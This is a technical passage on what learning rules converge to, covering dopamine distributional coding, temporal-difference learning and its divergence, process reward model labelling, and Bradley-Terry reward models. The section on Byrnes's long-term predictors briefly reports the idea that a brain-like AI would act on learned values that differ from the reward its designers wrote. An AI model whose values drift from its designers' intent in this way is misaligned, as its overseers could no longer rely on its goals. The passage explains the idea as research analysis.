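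They tested the idea on recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, at random. Each neuron has a *reversal point*, the amount at which its response changes from a drop in firing to a rise. A reward of 5 microlitres significantly raised firing in 13 of 40 neurons and lowered it in 10, whereas a shared prediction would give every neuron the same reversal point. The differences between neurons were consistent, since reversal points from half the trials predicted those from the other half.

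The account also predicts that neurons that weight positive errors more should have higher reversal points, and Dabney and colleagues found this correlation. They then estimated the distribution of rewards by treating the reversal points as expectiles, and recovered several of its peaks. In a second task, three odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. The response to the 50 per cent odour was significantly optimistic in 10 of 31 neurons and significantly pessimistic in 9. Chance would produce about 3 such neurons in total.

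Later work looked for the learned distribution in the striatum, the main target of these neurons. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Lowet, Zheng and colleagues gave mice the fixed and variable rewards from the example above, and added a third condition with no water. Two odours signalled each condition. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the fixed and variable rewards, so differences in behaviour could not explain differences in brain activity. Across nearly 14,000 recorded neurons, activity differed more between an odour for the fixed reward and one for the variable reward than between two odours for the same rewards.

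To test whether dopamine was necessary, Lowet and colleagues destroyed many of the dopamine inputs on one side of the brain in five mice before training. Information about variance on that side became weaker, but information about the mean remained. This fits the distributional account but doesn't establish why information about the mean remained. Some dopamine neurons may have escaped damage, the other side of the brain may have supplied the information, or learning the mean may not require dopamine.

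Lowet and colleagues also found that one type of striatal cell mainly represents the upper end of the reward distribution and another type the lower end. Stimulating or silencing either type changed the animals' licking in the pattern their model predicted. The model fitted almost as well with quantiles as with expectiles, so the experiment does not establish which of the two the brain learns.

A second study in *Nature* in 2025, described in the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025), varied the delay as well as the amount of water. Dopamine neurons differed in optimism and also in whether they gave more weight to immediate or delayed rewards. When the typical delay changed, the neurons adjusted, but the more optimistic neurons stayed more optimistic. Dabney and colleagues had predicted that this ranking by optimism would persist across tasks.

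The main dispute is over why the neurons differ. Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, assumed that the neurons convey as much information about the reward as possible for a limited amount of firing. In an efficient population, the neurons' reversal points are spread across the common rewards. Each neuron's response follows an S-shaped curve, and a high reversal point sits on a lower part of the curve, where it bends upward. Neurons with high reversal points therefore respond more steeply above the reversal point than below it, which matches the correlation Dabney and colleagues found.

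The efficient code also explains why neurons with higher thresholds have higher maximum responses and less steep response curves, which the distributional account does not explain without changes. However, the two theories are partly compatible. Schütt and colleagues propose that neurons reach the efficient arrangement through a learning rule much like the distributional one. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* suggests that the asymmetry could also come from how neurons normalise their responses to reward.

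If the asymmetry comes from the shape of a neuron's response, it may be weak evidence of how fast anything learns, so direct measurements of learning are more informative. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports such measurements in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, where neurons differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. This supports the distributional account, though in a different brain region from the dopamine neurons.

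The average prediction of a population of unequal learners equals the mean reward for every reward distribution only if their optimism and pessimism cancel. The dopamine neurons in the 2020 study came close to this balance, with an average α₊/(α₊ + α₋) of 0.48. But *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* fitted step sizes to neurons that project to different parts of the striatum, and two of the simulated populations consistently underestimated the reward.

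### Average reward and total reward

All these rules compare each reward with a prediction. The *decay rule*, which the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth proposed in 1998, makes no such comparison. It multiplies the value of every option by a constant A between 0 and 1 on each trial, and then adds any reward to the value of the chosen option:

V ← AV + r if the option was chosen

V ← AV otherwise

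Suppose a person chooses an option on a fraction q of trials, at random, and it pays μ on average. The average value stops changing when V = AV + qμ, so

V = qμ/(1 − A)

The decay rule tracks total reward, with older rewards counting less, so choosing an option twice as often doubles its value. Under the delta rule, q affects how quickly the value settles but not its final level.

In *A Case of Divergent Predictions Made by Delta and Decay Rule Learning*, Worthy, Otto and colleagues (2018) used this difference to test which rule people follow. Thirty-three students had 100 training trials choosing between A and B, which gave rewards with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, and 50 choosing between C and D, which gave rewards with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. A student who always chose the better option would receive about 65 rewards from A and about 37 from C. The students then faced new pairs, including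 A against C. The delta rule predicts that they will prefer C, which gives rewards more often, while the decay rule generally predicts that they will prefer A, which has given more rewards in total.

The students chose C on only 40 per cent of these trials. The decay rule also fitted the full set of choices better for 28 of the 33 students, but it left most of the variation in their choices unexplained. Thirty per cent of the students chose A more than 70 per cent of the time, and 15 per cent chose C that often.

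Another result fits neither rule well. When the students chose between B and C, they picked C only 43 per cent of the time, although it paid about twice as often as B and had given them more reward in total (an average of 41 payouts, compared with 23 for B). A preference for options from the more familiar pair could explain both results. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the delta rule doesn't fully explain these choices than that the decay rule does.

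### Ratings and correctness labels

The same balance conditions apply to reward models trained on individual scores. If people rate replies from 1 to 5 and training minimises the squared error, the model's score approaches the average rating for each prompt and reply. With absolute error, it approaches the median. Both results assume that the network can represent these values and has enough data to learn them.

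A *verifier* is a network that estimates whether a solution to a problem is correct. Developers can train one on solutions labelled 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, using the *cross-entropy* loss. If y is the label and v is the verifier's output, the loss is

−y ln v − (1 − y) ln(1 − v)

Suppose that a fraction p of solutions with certain features are correct. The average loss is then −p ln v − (1 − p) ln(1 − v), and setting its slope to zero gives

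p/v = (1 − p)/(1 − v)

so v = p. The verifier's output approaches the probability that a solution with those features has the right final answer. It does not approach the probability that the reasoning is sound, because a lucky guess also earns a label of 1.

The score matches p only if every example has equal weight. If only 20 per cent of the training solutions are correct, a developer may count each correct one four times to balance the two classes. The slope condition then has the same form as the balance condition for unequal step sizes, with 4 and 1 in place of α₊ and α₋. A solution with a true probability of 0.5 gets a score of 4 × 0.5/(4 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.8. The ranking of solutions stays the same, but a developer who accepts every solution scoring above 0.75 would accept many that have only a 0.5 probability of being correct.

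An average rating hides disagreement. If half the raters give a reply 5 and the other half give it 1, its average is 3, the same as for a reply that everyone rates 3. The median can hide it too. If 60 per cent of raters give a reply 5 and the rest give it 1, the median is 5, and it would stay at 5 if the share giving it 1 rose to 49 per cent. Comparison data can hide a similar split when developers pool the choices of different raters.

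Some recent reward models predict a distribution instead of a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a language model that assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. When a reply divides raters, the model can give high probability to both ends of the scale. Training uses pairs of replies in which a person preferred one, and raises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred reply is higher than a rating drawn for the other. Developers can also add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to tie the scale to absolute quality.

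The model was 2.9 to 7.4 per cent more accurate than earlier reward models on benchmarks that test whether a model ranks replies correctly. This improvement does not show that the predicted spread matches real disagreement, and comparisons alone may not determine the spread. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer reply X to reply Y. The model could fit this equally well by giving X a certain rating of 3 and Y a 70 per cent chance of 1 and a 30 per cent chance of 5, or by giving Y a certain 3 and X a 70 per cent chance of 5 and a 30 per cent chance of 1. Comparisons with other replies may narrow the possibilities, but individual ratings would show directly which reply divides people.

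To rank replies, a developer still has to turn each distribution into one number. The mean is again 3 for both the divisive reply and the one that everyone rates 3. The lower quartile, the value that a quarter of the ratings fall at or below, is 1 for the divisive reply and 3 for the other.

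## When the target includes the learner's own predictions

So far, every training signal has come from outside the learner, as a payout, a food pellet or a rating. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* builds part of the signal from the learner's own next prediction. This lets the learner predict rewards that arrive much later, but it may not converge, and if it does, it converges to a different quantity.

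### Learning from the next prediction

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained the idea with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. Under the delta rule, the forecaster waits until Saturday and corrects both forecasts towards the actual weather. Under TD learning, the forecaster raises the prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is ready. Arthur Samuel's checkers program (1959) had similarly adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next.

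With rewards, the quantity to predict is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ. If a reward r follows state s, and the next state is s′, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

This is the delta rule with r + γV(s′) as the training signal. If the learner stores a separate value for each state, the average correction is zero when

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

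which is known as the Bellman equation. Substituting the same equation for V(s′), and repeating, gives V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], the expected return. For γ below 1 there is no other solution. If two solutions differed by at most D in any state, the equation would imply that they differ by at most γD, so D must be zero.

Consider a corridor of three squares that pays 1 when the agent leaves the last square and nothing before that. With γ = 0.9, the TD values of the squares are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, whereas a delta-rule learner trained on immediate reward would predict 0, 0 and 1. Values also depend on the policy. If the agent starts to abandon the corridor at the second square half the time, the first two values fall to 0.405 and 0.45, although every square pays what it did before. (People who give feedback can mix up reward and value too.)

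### Eight episodes

A well-known example shows what TD learning assumes. A learner sees eight short episodes, with no discounting of rewards. One starts in state A, gives a reward of 0, moves to state B, gives another reward of 0 and ends. The other seven start in B and end after one reward, which is 1 in six of them and 0 in the seventh. The learner replays these episodes until its value estimates stop changing.

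Six of the eight visits to B produced a reward of 1, so every method gives B a value of 3/4. For A, averaging the observed returns gives 0, because the only episode that began there produced no reward. TD learning gives A a value of 3/4, because A gave a reward of 0 and led to B.

The TD answer assumes the *Markov property*, which means that what happens after B does not depend on how the agent got there. If that is true, all eight episodes are evidence about A's future, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, compared with about 0.43 for an average over one episode. With enough episodes from A, the two methods would agree.

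But suppose that passing through A breaks something, so that B never gives a reward afterwards. The correct value of A is then 0. More data in the same proportions would leave the TD value at 3/4, because the learner stores one value for B regardless of how B was reached. Averaging returns requires no assumption about B, so it gives the correct value here, but it learns more slowly when the Markov property holds.

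In Sutton's board-game example, a player reaches an unfamiliar position that leads to one known to lose 90 per cent of the time, but then happens to win. Learning from the final outcome rates the unfamiliar position as a certain win, while TD learning rates it as another bad position.

### The limit with shared features

Most problems have too many states for a separate value each, so the learner describes each state by a list of inputs x and predicts w·x. The TD rule becomes

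w ← w + α(r + γw·x′ − w·x)x

where x′ describes the next state. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Bellman Error Centering*, state the condition for the limit compactly: the product of the TD error and each input must average zero. Written out,

E[(r + γw·x′ − w·x)x] = 0

or E[x(x − γx′)ᵀ]w = E[rx]. This is the least-squares condition with r + γw·x′ in place of r. The learned value function is therefore the projection of its own target onto the features:

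V_w = Π(expected r + γV_w(s′))

where Π stands for projection, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. The solution generally differs from the projection of the true value function, because the target contains the features' errors.

To see the difference, take two states described by a single input, which is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. With a weight w, the predictions are w and 2w. Each state is equally likely to come next, whatever the current state. The first state gives a reward of 1, the second gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The true values are 5.5 and 4.5, and the weight that fits them best is 2.9.

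At a weight of w, the average next prediction is 1.5w. The TD error is 1 + 1.35w − w in the first state and 1.35w − 2w in the second. Multiplying each error by its input and setting the average to zero gives

½(1 + 0.35w) − ½(1.3w) = 0

so w = 1.05. The predictions are 1.05 and 2.11, far below both true values. Low predictions create low targets, which keep the predictions low.

### How large the error can be

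Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that linear TD learning converges with probability 1 under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the states form a Markov chain with a single long-run distribution that gives every state nonzero probability, and that the learner updates on states in the order the policy visits them. It also assumes that no input is a weighted sum of the others and that the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule.

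Their theorem covers a family of methods called TD(λ). With λ = 0, each TD error changes only the latest prediction, as in the rule above. With λ above 0, the error also changes earlier predictions, and the size of the change is multiplied by λγ for each step back. Sutton had shown that λ = 1, without discounting, produces the same total weight changes over an episode as the delta rule trained on the final outcome.

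Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter conference paper, give the error bound for a finite set of states:

‖V − V_w‖ ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × ‖V − ΠV‖

Here V is the true value function and ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size, weighted by how often each state is visited. The distance on the right is the smallest error the features allow, and the error from TD learning is at most that distance times the factor.

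| λ | Factor at γ = 0.9 | Factor at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the features can express the true values to within 0.1, one-step TD learning is guaranteed to end within 1 of them at γ = 0.9, but only within 10 at γ = 0.99. If the features can express the true values exactly, TD learning converges to them for every λ.

For λ = 0 the proof takes two steps. Replacing a value function by its target shrinks the distance between any two functions by at least a factor of γ, and projection never increases a distance. Therefore ‖ΠV − V_w‖ ≤ γ‖V − V_w‖. Adding the distance from V to ΠV gives

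‖V − V_w‖ ≤ ‖V − ΠV‖ + γ‖V − V_w‖

and rearranging produces the factor 1/(1 − γ). The bound is pessimistic, because V − ΠV is at right angles to every function the features can express. Using Pythagoras' theorem instead of simple addition reduces the factor to 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99. In the two-state example, the TD error is 1.7 times the smallest possible.

The bound tightens as λ increases, and at λ = 1 the limit is the projection of the true value function. But Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that many experiments have found faster learning with λ below 1. A designer with limited data may accept a less accurate limit to get near it sooner.

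### When the values grow without end

The requirement that the learner follow the policy's own visits is easy to violate, for example by learning from stored data or by evaluating one policy with data from another. With the delta rule, changing the mix of states only changes which errors count most, but TD learning can become unstable.

The simplest case again has two states with inputs 1 and 2, but now no state pays anything and the first always leads to the second. The correct weight is 0. If the program updates only on the step from the first state to the second, the rule is

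w ← w + α(2γw − w) = (1 + α(2γ − 1))w

For any γ above 1/2, the multiplier exceeds 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 it is 1.08, so any nonzero weight doubles about every nine updates. Each update moves the prediction for the first state towards the target, but it moves the target 1.8 times as far. Reducing the step size only slows the growth.

In the example with rewards, the policy spends half its time in each state. The table shows what happens if the program draws a larger share of its updates from the first state.

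| Share of updates from first state | Best-fitting weight | TD limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.90 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 3.45 | 4.83 |
| 75% | 3.64 | 12.0 |
| 80% | 3.88 | None: the weight grows without limit |

Following the policy prevents this because an agent that enters the second state must also leave it, and the update on leaving lowers the weight again. For a single input, the average gap shrinks if γE[xx′] is less than E[x²]. When the agent follows the policy, x and x′ have the same long-run distribution, so E[xx′] cannot exceed E[x²], and the condition holds for every γ below 1.

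Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that whenever states are sampled at different frequencies than the policy visits them, one-step TD learning diverges for some Markov chain with the policy's visit frequencies and some set of features. With λ = 1, the averaged rule remains stable because its target is the actual return, which contains no predictions. They also constructed a nonlinear predictor that diverges even when states are sampled by following the policy, but they called it contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could also diverge.

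### The error floor with constant steps

With a constant step size, the weights in TD learning keep fluctuating, and correlated data can bias their mean, as with other linear rules. *A Diffusion Approximation for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Features under Markovian Noise* (Forzo, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average squared distance from the TD solution by the sum of a term that fades over time and one that does not. The second term is proportional to the step size, to how long correlations in the data last, and to the number of directions in which the updates are noisy. Noise adds the most error along directions where the average correction is weak. Correlations can raise or lower the actual noise, depending on their sign.

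In one set of simulations, correlation between samples made little difference to the floor. *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) studies a TD method that learns the whole distribution of returns. The method's measured floor was proportional to the step size from 0.002 to 0.2, and the floors for data from a continuous path and for independent samples were within 12 per cent of each other.

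These results are compatible. When the learner can represent every state's value exactly, the TD error at the solution averages zero in each state, so successive errors are uncorrelated even when successive states are correlated. With too few features, the average error is positive in some states and negative in others, so a path that stays among similar states produces runs of errors with the same sign.

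Researchers need to treat the bias separately from the noise. Zeng, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Self-Normalized Inference for Constant-Stepsize Temporal-Difference Learning under Markovian Sampling*, point out that a confidence interval can cover the mean of the fluctuating weights and still miss the TD solution. They therefore apply Richardson-Romberg extrapolation to learners on the same path before computing the interval. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) confirms that independent samples remove the bias in a five-state example of TD with correction, a variant of TD that adds a second set of weights to avoid divergence.

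None of this work addresses the gap between the TD solution and the true value function. Even if a designer reduces the step size until the noise and bias are negligible, the two-state learner will still predict 1.05 and 2.11.

### A predictor that supervises itself

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that the brain contains many circuits of a related kind, which he calls *long-term predictors*. Each has a component that learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second ahead, say 0.3 seconds. Sometimes innate circuitry supplies the correct signal, which Byrnes calls an *override*. Otherwise, the circuit sends the component's own output back to it as the signal to predict.

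His first example is digestive enzyme production. If an animal is eating without enough enzymes, innate circuitry overrides the predictor and triggers more production. If production has continued for a long time without food, the circuitry stops it. Otherwise, the body produces whatever amount the predictor outputs.

Although the component looks only 0.3 seconds ahead, it learns to anticipate overrides that are minutes away. Suppose the situation stays constant, so the prediction is a single number V, and an override with average value R arrives at each moment with probability p. Between overrides, the target equals the prediction and the error is zero. The average correction is therefore

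α × p(R − V)

and V converges to R however rare the overrides are. A small p only makes learning slower. When the situation changes between overrides, the new prediction becomes the target for the old one, as in TD learning.

The predictor converges to the expected value of the next override, whereas a standard value function predicts the discounted sum of all later rewards. If a reward of 1 arrives every minute, starting now, and the discount factor is 0.9 per minute, the discounted sum is 10 but the next override is 1. In a game of Go, where the only reward comes at the end, the two are the same apart from discounting. Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to predicting the next override, partly because people don't remember 40 seconds of pain from a stubbed toe as twice as bad as 20 seconds.

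Byrnes applies the same model to motivation. A person who feels cold thinks of a sweater and walks upstairs to get it. Putting on the sweater produces an override that marks the outcome as good. No such signal arrives during the walk, so only the prediction keeps the person going. Byrnes infers that a brain-like AI would also act on its learned guess about which thoughts and plans are good. Its values would depend on which concepts were active when past overrides arrived, and the guess could differ from the reward its designers wrote. The guess could also change with how the AI thinks about an activity, just as a person can like golf when it is described one way and dislike it when it is described another way.

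Byrnes presents the circuit as a toy model that he has not simulated, and acknowledges that the anatomical evidence is inconclusive. One of several objections from readers is that zero error does not imply a steady prediction, since an output that oscillates with a period of exactly 0.3 seconds would also match its own later value. Byrnes replied that the component computes its output from the current situation, so a constant situation gives a constant output unless the weights change, and they change slowly. That answer depends on the component having no internal clock, but real neurons can fire rhythmically with constant input.

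Speed is another difficulty, because ordinary TD learning can pass information back one step per repetition. If each step lasts 0.3 seconds, a holiday planned a month ahead is about ten million steps away. Byrnes answers that the thought "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus to the restaurant and during the meal, so a single experience can teach the predictor about both. This works only if the brain already has a concept that links the two moments. What the predictor converges to then depends on the available concepts, just as the limit of linear TD learning depends on its features.

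The model also needs a way to ignore irrelevant changes. If a phone alarm interrupts someone doing mathematics, the change in mood isn't evidence about the last step of the calculation. Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly sets the step size to zero. But if learning pauses more often after bad surprises than after good ones, the remaining corrections no longer cancel out when the prediction equals the expected override. The proposal does not specify the timing of the pauses precisely enough to calculate the resulting bias.

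### Rewards for single steps of reasoning

A language model that writes out a solution also moves through a sequence of states, each consisting of the problem and the steps so far. A *process reward model* scores each step, unlike a verifier that scores only the finished solution. Labeling steps by hand is expensive, so many developers generate the labels automatically.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a method that labels a step by having another model, the *completer*, write several continuations from it, known as rollouts. The label depends on how many rollouts reach the correct final answer.

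A soft label is the fraction of rollouts from a step that succeed. If the completer succeeds from that step with probability p, the labels average p, and the prediction of a process reward model trained on them with squared error or cross-entropy approaches p. With eight rollouts and p = 0.5, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a model can overfit this noise, and proposes training on the count of successes instead of treating the fraction as exact.

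A hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts, its average is 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Completer's chance of success | Limit with soft labels | Limit with hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.996 |

Hard labels therefore make weak evidence look strong. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that a positive label is less reliable when fewer rollouts succeeded, and uses the average success rate to select training data.

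Both limits depend on the completer. Suppose that after a correct but difficult step, a weak completer has a 20 per cent chance of finishing correctly and a strong one has a 90 per cent chance. The step's soft labels then average 0.2 with the weak completer and 0.9 with the strong one. If the strong completer recovers from a certain arithmetic mistake 70 per cent of the time, its soft labels for that mistake average 0.7, well above the weak completer's average for the correct step.

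Whether this is an error depends on the intended reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers define process reward as the chance of eventual success and others as the correctness of the step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a partial solution that contains an error as wrong whatever follows, but a rollout label can rise again after the completer repairs the error.

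### Measuring the gap

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of labels. They tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. They also used each model to choose the best of eight solutions.

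| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels were worst for finding errors and best for choosing answers, as one would expect if they train the predictor to estimate the chance of success. However, the differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote did better, at 66.2 per cent.

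The results by difficulty fit the same explanation. On easy school problems, the rollout-trained model scored 74.0 and the human-trained model 68.2. On olympiad problems, the rollout-trained model scored 19.4 and the human-trained model 50.7, and the rollout-trained model wrongly reported errors in more than half of the correct solutions. A completer often fails on hard problems even after a correct start, so its failures are weak evidence of errors in the earlier steps.

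*Math-Shepherd* acknowledged noise in its labels but reported that its model outperformed one trained on human labels. It did not determine the effect of the noise. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data scored 28.9 on ProcessBench.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared rollout labels from four completers with human labels on 3,400 solutions to find where the rollout labels were wrong. Labels that placed the first error too early came mainly from problems the completer seldom solved. Labels that placed it too late occurred because the completer had repaired the real error. For a strong mathematical model, these late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

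A better completer therefore trades one kind of error for the other. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), Xie, Xu and colleagues found that hard labels from seven completers matched human step labels only 61 to 67 per cent of the time. A general model with 32 billion parameters matched 63 per cent, slightly fewer than a mathematical model with 1.5 billion. More rollouts did not close the gap, since they only make the estimate of p more precise. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) adds that models trained to reflect on their work make the problem worse, because they correct themselves more often.

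Several remedies change the training signal. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the first error. This discarded about 60 per cent of the data, yet the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Ding and colleagues divided the success rate from a step by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and capped the result at 1. A step that leaves a weak completer's chances unchanged then scores 1, but so does a mistake that the completer always repairs. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes process advantage verifiers, which add credit for how much a step improves a reference model's chances. A correct step that merely restates the problem earns no added credit.

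Xie and colleagues handled repaired mistakes by having a language-model judge read each successful rollout and count it as a failure if a later step had corrected the step being evaluated. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with human labels rose to 67–69 per cent. A model trained on labels corrected by that judge scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4 without the correction.

They then retrained the model in several rounds, replacing a label with the model's prediction wherever the two differed strongly. This raised the score to 57.4. The target again included the learner's own predictions. If the model is confidently wrong about some kind of step, its mistakes replace correct labels, and the next round has less evidence against them. The higher score suggests that the replacements corrected more labels than they spoiled on these problems, but repeating the procedure adds no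 new information about which steps are correct.

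## What reward models trained on comparisons converge to

Verifiers and process reward models learn from labels on a single solution or step. Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into scores. If replies A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

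p = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

### A delta rule for comparisons

Let the label y be 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 if the rater prefers B. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as for a verifier, which here is −ln p if A wins and −ln(1 − p) if B wins. The slope of this loss with respect to the score difference is −(y − p), because a factor of p(1 − p) from the logistic function cancels the same factor in the loss. If the score is a weighted sum of features, w·x, the score difference is w·(x_A − x_B), and a gradient step is

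w ← w + α(y − p)(x_A − x_B)

This update is the delta rule, with the label as the training signal, the predicted preference probability as the prediction, and the differences in features as the inputs.

Suppose A cites one more source than B and is two paragraphs longer, and both weights start at zero. The predicted probability that the rater prefers A is then 0.5. If the rater does prefer A, one update with a step size of 0.1 raises the weight on sources by 0.05 and the weight on length by 0.1, whatever the rater's reason was. The predicted probability rises to 0.56. In a neural network, the difference between the gradients of the two scores takes the place of the feature difference x_A − x_B.

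### The limit is the log-odds

Now suppose every reply has its own adjustable score, and a fraction q of raters prefer A to B. The average correction is zero when p = q. Solving for the score difference gives

s_A − s_B = ln(q/(1 − q))

which is the log-odds of the preference.

| Raters who prefer A | Score difference in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
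| 99% | 4.60 |

The difference between the rewards for responses A and B measures how reliably raters choose A over B, which may not match how much better A is. A trivial improvement that every rater notices produces a larger difference than a serious error that few notice. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of choosing A is a logistic function of how much better A is than B.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the shape of the curve that converts reward differences into win probabilities as unknown. Assuming the wrong shape can prevent an exact fit even when a true reward exists. Suppose the noise in raters' judgements follows a normal distribution, and the true rewards of replies A, B and C are each one standard deviation of that noise apart. A beats B and B beats C 84 per cent of the time, and A beats C 97.7 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1.67,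 1.67 and 3.76, but a model that assumes a logistic curve can fit them exactly only if the third is the sum of the first two, 3.34. The fitted scores still rank the three replies correctly.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding the same number to the scores of two replies does not change their difference. Since raters compare only replies to the same prompt, the data determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes this for its general setting. A reward model could fit every comparison and still give 8 to the worst proof and 5 to the best poem. The constant does not affect a developer's choice among replies to one prompt, but it matters if the developer discards every reply that scores below 2, or uses the scores to find the prompts that a language model handles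 worst.

The same gap can occur within a prompt. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of replies, the comparisons don't determine how much higher one group's reward should be than the other's. In a model with features, comparisons give no information about any direction outside the span of the differences between compared replies. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about weights on several reward measures. For instance, if the two replies in every pair are equally polite, the weight on politeness stays at its starting value.

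### Scores that never stop growing

If all raters prefer A, then q is 1 and the log-odds are infinite. The correction 1 − p shrinks but stays positive, so the score difference keeps rising, more and more slowly. With a separate score for each reply and a step size of 0.1, the difference reaches about 2.9 after 100 updates, 5.3 after 1,000 and 7.6 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the difference.

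Scores can diverge even when few pairs are unanimous. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) cites a 1957 result by Ford that a unique finite solution exists if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. A reply that never loses breaks this condition, because no arrow leads to it. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that when the condition fails, some estimated probabilities can reach 0 or 1, so some scores have no finite estimate.

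When a preference dataset has only one label for a pair of replies, no other label can contradict it. A reward model that could set each reply's score independently would therefore widen the gap between the two scores indefinitely. Real reward models share weights across prompts, so contradictory choices on similar pairs limit this growth. But a network large enough to fit every label can still widen the gaps for as long as training continues.

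Developers can stop the growth by penalising large scores. If the penalty is 0.005 times the sum of the squared scores, it, rather than the data, makes the difference for a unanimous pair settle at about 3.9, a predicted preference of 98 per cent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes another remedy, identity preference optimisation, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. It replaces the logistic loss with the squared gap between a target of 1 and the winner's lead over the loser. Applied to scores, this loss makes the difference converge to 2q − 1, which is 0.5 for 75 per cent agreement and 1 for a unanimous pair.

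### When the scores are right

Several theorems state when comparisons recover the intended reward, and they generally assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected training loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by its frequency. This divergence is zero only when the two probabilities are equal, so if the model can produce scores that fit all the true probabilities, training to the minimum recovers those probabilities for every pair that occurs in the data.

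Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees an exact fit. For each prompt, the winning and losing replies are drawn independently from two separate sources. The ideal score of a reply is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. A developer could arrange this by treating a strong model's replies as winners and a weak model's as losers, but the scores would measure whatever distinguishes the two models. Suppose the strong model writes 60 per cent of its replies as lists, the weak model writes 20 per cent as lists, and they are otherwise identical. When a list is compared with a paragraph, the odds that the list is the winner are (0.6 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.2), or 6 to 1. A list therefore scores 1.79 points (the natural logarithm of 6) more than a paragraph, even if no reader prefers lists.

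In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proved that the learned difference in reward between any two replies converges to the difference under an idealised human reward. They assume that judgements scatter around the true difference with logistic noise and that, as the data grow, knowing one reply's learned score leaves no uncertainty about any other's. Much of the result follows from the second assumption, which requires the data and the model eventually to determine every difference. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study learned scores that are weighted sums of d features. They find that the statistical part of the resulting policy's shortfall shrinks like √(d/n) with n comparisons. If the true reward is not such a sum, their bound also includes a constant that more data does not reduce.

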